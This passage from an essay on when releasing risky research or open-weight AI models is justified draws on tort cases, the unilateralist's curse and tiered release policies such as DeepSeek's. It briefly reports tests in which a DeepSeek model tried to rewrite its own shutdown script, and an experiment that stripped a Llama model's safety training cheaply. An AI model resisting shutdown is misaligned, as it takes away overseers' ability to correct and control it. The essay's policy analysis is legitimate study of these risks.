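The House of Lords then had to decide how much each employer should pay. In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), it decided by four to one that each should pay only in proportion to its contribution, as CMS's *House of Lords judgment on proportionate damages for asbestos claims* explains. This treats an employer's wrong as the risk it created, much as the risk-imposition account does. Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma later that year. As the UK Supreme Court explained in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), responsible employers are now jointly and severally liable, so a victim can recover the whole sum from any one of them. That employer can then try to recover part of it from the others. The change puts victims first, because they no longer lose out when some of the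 employers have gone out of business.

The Supreme Court of California took a different approach in *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Pregnant women had taken a drug called DES to prevent miscarriage, and years later some of their daughters developed cancer. About 200 companies had made the drug, and the daughters couldn't tell whose pills their mothers had taken. The court let them recover damages from each company they sued in proportion to its share of the market, unless the company could prove that it hadn't made the pills their mothers took. Over many cases, a company with a tenth of the market would pay for about a tenth of the harm. The principle is that each company should pay for roughly as much harm as it caused, even if nobody can tell which victims it harmed.

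Under joint and several liability, the families could demand the whole $100 billion from laboratory seven, which would owe only $5 billion if liability were split into twenty equal shares. The companies in *Sindell* sold the same drug, but the laboratories published different results that were dangerous only in combination, so there is no market to divide. Readership would be a poor substitute for market share, because a paper with few readers might contain the step that the attackers couldn't work out for themselves. *Barker* requires an estimate of how much risk each defendant created. That would be easy in version A, but in version B it depends on the order of publication, and a real court wouldn't know which values of T are possible.

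These cases also have no counterpart to the attackers, because asbestos and DES made people ill without anyone deciding to use them as weapons. A court would have to decide whether the attackers' choice relieved the laboratories of liability, and the cases of the heroin supplier and the careless decorator support opposite answers.

Above all, the employers in these cases were held liable for exposure that they had a duty to prevent. Mr Wardlaw's employer was not liable for the dust from the hammer, though that dust was just as harmful, because the employer had done nothing wrong in producing it. To hold laboratory seven liable in the same way, a court would first have to decide that the laboratory should not have published.

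## When a risky publication or release is justified

To decide whether laboratory seven should have published, a court would have to consider its reasons for publishing as well as the risk. Imposing a risk may be only pro tanto wrong, so a large enough benefit could justify it. But people usually also ask whether the laboratory could have achieved the benefit more safely, who would benefit, who made the decision, and how carefully anyone looked into the danger. Each question suggests a condition for a justified release, though each condition has exceptions.

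### Benefits, harms and safer alternatives

The simplest condition is that the expected benefits exceed the expected harms, but this seems insufficient. In version A, laboratory seven would meet the condition if its publication saved more than 250 lives in expectation. Suppose it publishes a method for designing drugs that would save 1,000 lives, along with a program that anyone can run. Drug researchers need only the method, and the program creates most of the risk. The benefits exceed the harms, yet releasing the program seems wrong because it endangers people without adding to the benefits.

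We could therefore also require that no less risky form of release would provide most of the benefit. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from a non-profit coalition of companies and research groups, suggests removing dangerous details from a paper, releasing the work in stages, or giving the code only to vetted people. A laboratory can also wait, or warn defenders first. Its options might look like this, using invented figures.

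| What laboratory seven does | Lives saved | Deaths added | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything now | 1,000 | 250 | 750 |
| Warns defenders and publishes three months later | 950 | 150 | 800 |
| Gives access only to vetted researchers | 900 | 25 | 875 |
| Never releases the result | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Publishing everything does more good than harm, but vetted access saves 125 more people. A laboratory that never releases the result, as in the last row, is also making a choice. It adds no deaths, but 1,000 people die whom it could have saved.

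The second condition can also be too strict. Suppose full publication would add only two deaths and vetted access would add one. Vetted access still secures 90 percent of the benefit, so the condition forbids full publication, but following it would lose 100 lives to save one. It seems better to compare all the options, including how much benefit would be lost by choosing each safer one.

Vetted access has working examples outside AI. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point to medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which give data only to approved researchers who meet security standards. They also suggest sandboxes, in which people can experiment with a model without handling its weights. Both need staff and money for as long as people use them, whereas a developer who has posted weights online doesn't have to do anything more.

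### What openness provides

The table counts only the lives that the result saves directly, but much of the case for openness rests on other benefits. Outsiders can find mistakes that a developer missed or didn't want to look for. If nobody else can repeat an experiment, other scientists have to trust the developer's claims, including the claim that a model is safe. Publication can also help defenders, sometimes more than it helps attackers.

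Open weights spread these benefits widely. Toh and Jain (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026) want to restrict the most capable models, but they acknowledge that open weights let people keep their data private, adapt a model to a neglected language, and depend less on a few providers. By early August, more than 270 organisations had signed an industry letter making similar points (EconoTimes, *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*, 2026). According to Masnick (*Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, 2026), the chipmaker Nvidia organised the letter, OpenAI and Google signed it only after people noticed their absence, and Anthropic didn't sign. All these companies have money at stake, because Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and companies that charge for closed models compete with free ones.

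Open release also limits the power of companies and governments. If three companies hold all the best models, they decide who may use them and for what, and a government that controls those companies can make these decisions itself. Suppose an abuse of power would kill 10,000 people, and withholding a model makes it three percentage points more likely. Withholding then adds 300 expected deaths, compared with 250 from laboratory seven's publication in version A. Nobody can measure this increase in risk with any confidence, but a laboratory that leaves it out of its calculation is treating it as zero.

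Safer forms of release preserve some of these benefits better than others. Vetted outsiders can repeat experiments and search for faults even if the weights aren't public. But they still depend on whoever vets them, since a company or agency that grants access can also withdraw it. Toh and Jain admit that restriction concentrates capability in fewer hands, and that giving vetted researchers access reduces this concentration but doesn't eliminate it. So the argument about power is the hardest for supporters of restricted access to answer.

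### Sharing the benefit

A third condition is that the people exposed to a risk share fairly in the benefit. A company that hosts its model can limit access to customers in rich countries, even though an attack that uses the model could happen anywhere. Open weights spread the benefit more fairly, at least among people with suitable hardware.

This condition rules out a case that the first one wrongly allows. At the earlier figure of $10 million per death, the harm from laboratory seven's publication comes to $2.5 billion. A result that earned its investors $3 billion and helped nobody else would pass a test that weighs benefits against harms, but killing strangers to enrich investors is plainly wrong.

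However, fairness can't require that everyone at risk gain. Suppose the result would benefit only 5,000 people, by curing them of a fatal inherited disease. The other 8 billion people know they don't have the disease, and each would bear an extra 1 in 32 million risk of death. Publication still seems permissible, because the 5,000 would otherwise die and the burden on each of the others is tiny. The condition is more plausible as a rule against endangering people mainly to benefit others who are already better off.

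### How strong the evidence should be

The laboratory that wants to publish usually produces the estimates of lives saved and lost. William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, responds with a stricter standard in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024). He thinks nobody should impose significant risks on others "without overwhelming evidence of net benefit". The developer should examine the benefits at least as rigorously as the harms, and independent people should review the case. A benefit 1.1 times the harm isn't enough, though one ten times the harm might be.

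By that standard, laboratory seven would need to save 2,500 lives to justify 250 deaths. Publishing everything about its drug method would fail the test because it would save only 1,000. Vetted access would pass easily because it would save 36 lives for every death.

A large margin of benefit over harm protects against errors in the estimates. Suppose a laboratory estimates that publishing a result would save 2,000 lives and cause 250 deaths, but it has overestimated the benefit by a factor of two and underestimated the harm by a factor of five. Publication would then save 1,000 people and kill 1,250. If the laboratory's estimates were right, however, and it withheld the result because it fell short of the margin, 1,750 more people would die than if it had published. The margin could therefore reasonably shrink when independent reviewers have made the estimates more reliable.

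Saunders also ranks the kinds of evidence of safety a developer might offer. A mathematical proof would be best, but he thinks it is impossible for AI. He ranks three kinds below it: a precise theory of the technology, an argument for safety that scientists broadly accept, and extensive tests that try to find a danger and fail. He considers it unacceptably dangerous to release a potentially catastrophic system after only patching a dangerous behaviour that nobody understands. He ranks "vibes" last, meaning the impression of people who have used the system briefly and seen nothing go wrong. He doubts that developers can show that the risk alone is acceptably small, so he expects them to have to weigh benefits too.

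He is more afraid of acting than of failing to act, because some disasters are irreversible. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* uses the same reasoning to argue for testing open-weight models before release. It says that DeepSeek's V3.2 is unlikely to be dangerous, but that some future model will be, and nobody will be able to take it back. A laboratory that holds back can still publish next year, but the deaths of patients in the meantime are irreversible too. Waiting therefore makes sense only if the laboratory will use the time to learn something or reduce the danger.

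We can calculate when a delay for review is worth it. Suppose a result would save 2,000 lives, but there is a 10 percent chance that it has a hidden danger that would kill 5,000 people. A three-month review would show whether the danger exists, but the delay would mean that a safe result saves 100 fewer lives. Publishing now saves an average of 2,000 − 500 = 1,500 lives. Reviewing first leads to publication in 90 percent of cases and saves 1,900 lives in each, for an average of 1,710, which is 210 more than publishing now. If the chance of a hidden danger were only 1 percent, publishing now would save an average of 1,950 lives and reviewing first would save 1,881, so it would be better to publish without the review.

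That gives a fairly precise meaning to a fourth condition, that the laboratory should investigate the risk with care in proportion to the stakes. Meeting this condition isn't enough to justify a release. If a laboratory commissioned an excellent investigation, learned that its result had a one in five chance of killing 10,000 people, and published anyway to win a prize, its care would only make the decision harder to excuse.

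The size of a scientific advance does not reliably indicate how much harm it could do. Partnership on AI suggests that authors should discuss the consequences of a paper in proportion to its contribution, but notes that even a small improvement can push a harmful technology past a tipping point. In version B, the fifteenth result could be the least interesting of the twenty. Partnership on AI therefore leaves such cases to a separate review, which can delay or withhold a paper.

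### When one optimist is enough

The last condition is that the decision shouldn't fall to whoever is most optimistic. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced rabbits and hadn't, but one person's misjudgement was enough for rabbits to overrun large areas of farmland.

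Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) illustrate the "unilateralist's curse" with this example in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose ten groups could each release the same dangerous model, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one releases the model is about 65 percent. This is true even if no group is selfish or unusually careless and the groups' errors do not lean towards optimism on average.

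A harmful release becomes more likely as the number of groups able to make it grows. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each group estimates the value of a release with a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, each group has about a 16 percent chance of thinking the release would do good. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent with four groups and 97 percent with twenty.

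Version B is much safer in this respect, because no single publication is enough to cause the harm. If each of the twenty laboratories has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that fifteen or more do so is about 1 in 100 billion. The curse is a bigger problem for a finished tool that many groups could release than for a misuse that needs many pieces.

One of the three remedies Bostrom and colleagues propose is for the groups to share their information and reasoning. This may settle the disagreement, though sometimes the information itself is dangerous. Another is for each group to become more cautious, as sensible bidders do at an auction, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. Each group should ask how good the release is likely to be if every other group has judged against it. In one version of the model, a lone group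 should act on any positive estimate, but each group needs an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations when there are two groups, and at least 1 when there are four.

The third remedy is to let the group as a whole decide, even if members still disagree. The ten groups could use any of several decision rules, which would lead to very different results.

| Rule for the ten groups | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a safe one |
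|---|---|---|
| Any group may release it | 65% | Almost zero |
| One group, chosen in advance, decides | 10% | 10% |
| At least six must agree | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| All ten must agree | Almost zero | 65% |

The last column assumes that each group also has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous. Giving every group a veto then produces the opposite curse, in which the most pessimistic group blocks a useful release. Of these four rules, only a majority vote keeps both kinds of error below 1 percent.

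But these figures are correct only if the groups' errors are independent. If all ten groups rely on the same faulty test, they will all be right or all be wrong, and a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of release whether one group decides or they all vote. Deferring to the others would then make a group more confident but no more accurate. Worse, a group that had found the fault in the test would have to stay silent if the majority disagreed.

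History gives other reasons for doubt. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, argues that unilateral action usually benefits people, and observes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues accept that many advances came from dissenters, though they suspect that we remember the successes better than the failures. They add that earlier scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse would have helped by counteracting their deference. They also suggest counting the votes of the people a decision affects, which might have favoured Ellsberg.

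Another difference is that the model assumes every group cares only about the common good. Suppose a researcher discovers that ten companies' AI systems share a dangerous fault, which the companies want to keep secret. The researcher may be alone in favouring publication, but the companies' objections are poor evidence that it would do harm. Outvoted people have more reason to defer when the others know as much as they do and have nothing to gain from silence.

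### Publication norms and tiered release

Scientists have sometimes arranged to decide jointly. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. Because the pause had a purpose and an end date, the scientists did not have to choose between reckless publication and permanent secrecy.

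Partnership on AI's 2021 recommendations rely more on habits within the field. Researchers should discuss the possible consequences of their work and report how much computing it required, which indicates what it would cost someone else to build something similar. Research leaders should review possible harms early and praise people who identify them. Peer reviewers should check whether authors have thought seriously about consequences, but a separate panel with wider expertise should decide whether a paper is too risky to publish in full. Otherwise, authors will have a reason to hide risks that they expect would get their paper rejected.

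The white paper acknowledges that reviews take time, that authors may play down a contribution to escape scrutiny, and that a published list of possible misuses may give someone ideas. A completed form can also make people feel safer than they are. Even expert bodies can be unsure. A US biosecurity board once recommended removing parts of some bird flu research, then reversed its advice after seeing a revised manuscript.

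More recent proposals focus on models and include several levels of access. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggests publishing papers first, then offering hosted access, and releasing the weights once people better understand the model's safety. That order suits a model whose weights are the main danger, but not a dangerous method, because a laboratory can't recall a published paper, just as it can't recall released weights.

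On 3 December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a policy of this kind. The policy sorts models into three levels (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek Publishes AI Risk Management Policy*). An L1 model is less capable than the strongest existing open-weight model, and DeepSeek may release its weights after ordinary safety assessments. An L2 model is at least as capable as the strongest open-weight model but less capable than the best closed models, and its release requires further analysis and approval from an internal ethics committee. An L3 model matches or exceeds the best closed models, and DeepSeek will release its weights only if tests show that the remaining risk is well below the company's limits.

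| Proposal | What access depends on | Who decides | The most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Demonstrated safety | Developers, under standards that public safety institutes help to write | Perhaps too dangerous for any open release |
| Toh and Jain | Capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record | Independent public bodies | Vetted organisations only, with no downloads |
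| DeepSeek | Capability compared with existing models in each area of risk | The company's own committee | Open weights if the remaining risk is low enough |

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that under DeepSeek's policy, approval for hosted access doesn't count as approval for open weights. *DeepSeek Sets a "Threshold" for Open Source* (Zhao, 2026) adds that before releasing weights, the company will also test the model without the filters that protect its hosted service. In tests by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without such filters and 12 percent with them.

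Switching off the filters may not be enough, because attackers can also retrain the model. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large Llama model for less than $200. Another weakness of the L1 standard is that it loosens whenever someone releases a stronger open-weight model.

The proposals differ most on who decides. DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members from its management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and can invite outside experts. Saunders would want people without a conflict of interest to take part, and Toh and Jain would give the decision to public bodies. An internal committee does little about the unilateralist's curse, because the companies with the most permissive committees will still release the most. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, Mistral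 and DeepSeek, so standards varied before DeepSeek published its policy. But public bodies in different countries could face the same problem, and Toh and Jain admit that their scheme would need international coordination.

### Four releases compared

The conditions help to weigh the reasons for and against a release, but the four accounts differ on where the reasons against it come from. Four examples show how much this difference matters in practice.

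| Release | Expected harm | Causal contribution | Participation | Risk imposition | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A paper on cheaper training | Weak objection if others will soon find the method | Weak objection, since any misuse is remote | Objection only if the field ought to hold back | Weak objection | Mostly |
| Open weights near the frontier | Strong objection if attackers gain something new | Objection if attackers use the model | The staff share responsibility for any harm | Strong objection if people's risk rises | Yes, if attackers gain something new |
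| A tool that finds software flaws, given to defenders first | Supports release | Contributes mainly to defence | Supports a joint defence | Protects the people it endangers | Yes |
| A safety result that also raises capability | Depends on the total risk | Contributes to both safety and danger | Depends on the project it serves | Depends on each person's total risk | No |

Suppose a university group halves the cost of training a model, and another group would probably find the same method within six months. Publishing brings forward both the harms and the benefits by six months, including the chance for poorer universities to study models they couldn't afford to train. Criminals might one day use the method, but they would have to do a great deal more before anyone died. All four accounts seem to permit this paper. A long series of such papers is more worrying. Ten halvings would cut the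 cost of a $100 million training run to less than $100,000. If that put a dangerous model within many people's reach, Kahn's duty of restraint might apply to the field even though there was no strong objection to any single paper.

An open-weight release near the frontier is harder to justify. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed open weights for such a capable model. If such a model lets attackers do something new, every account gives a reason against releasing it, and the developer would need strong evidence of a much larger benefit.

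The accounts give different results if an equally capable open-weight model is already available and attackers can switch to it easily. The expected-harm objection then almost disappears, and so does the complaint of anyone whose risk stays the same. But if attackers happen to use the new model, its release is still a cause of the resulting deaths, and on Kutz's view the staff who worked on it still have to answer for them. Causation and staff accountability seem more relevant to what the developer owes afterwards than to whether it should withhold a model that offers real benefits.

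How a laboratory releases a tool that finds software flaws matters more than whether it does. If it gives the tool to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the people at risk also gain because they use the software that the defenders repair. If it never widened access, small projects that nobody thought to invite would go without the tool while attackers developed their own. All four accounts can therefore support giving defenders a head start and then widening access as they fix the flaws.

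People disagree most about the safety result. Suppose a method makes AI models easier to control, which also makes them more useful, so companies build more of them. Without the method, companies would build ten powerful models, each with an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The method lowers each model's chance to 1.5 percent.

| | Number of models | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
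|---|---|---|
| Without the method | 10 | 18.3% |
| With the method and slightly more building | 12 | 16.6% |
| With the method and much more building | 15 | 20.3% |

The method makes every model safer, but it makes people as a whole safer only if companies build no more than thirteen models. On the expected-harm account, and on an account based on the risk to each person, whether release is justified depends on how many they build. On the causal account, there are reasons for and against release even when the total risk falls, because the method may help to cause a catastrophe in one of the additional models. On a participation account, it also matters whether the researchers are helping a company to race ahead or working independently to make existing models safer.

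A researcher who can't predict how many models companies will build could share the method with the safety teams of companies already building such models before publishing it. That would achieve most of the reduction in risk for the ten models, while giving other companies less reason to build new ones than immediate publication would.
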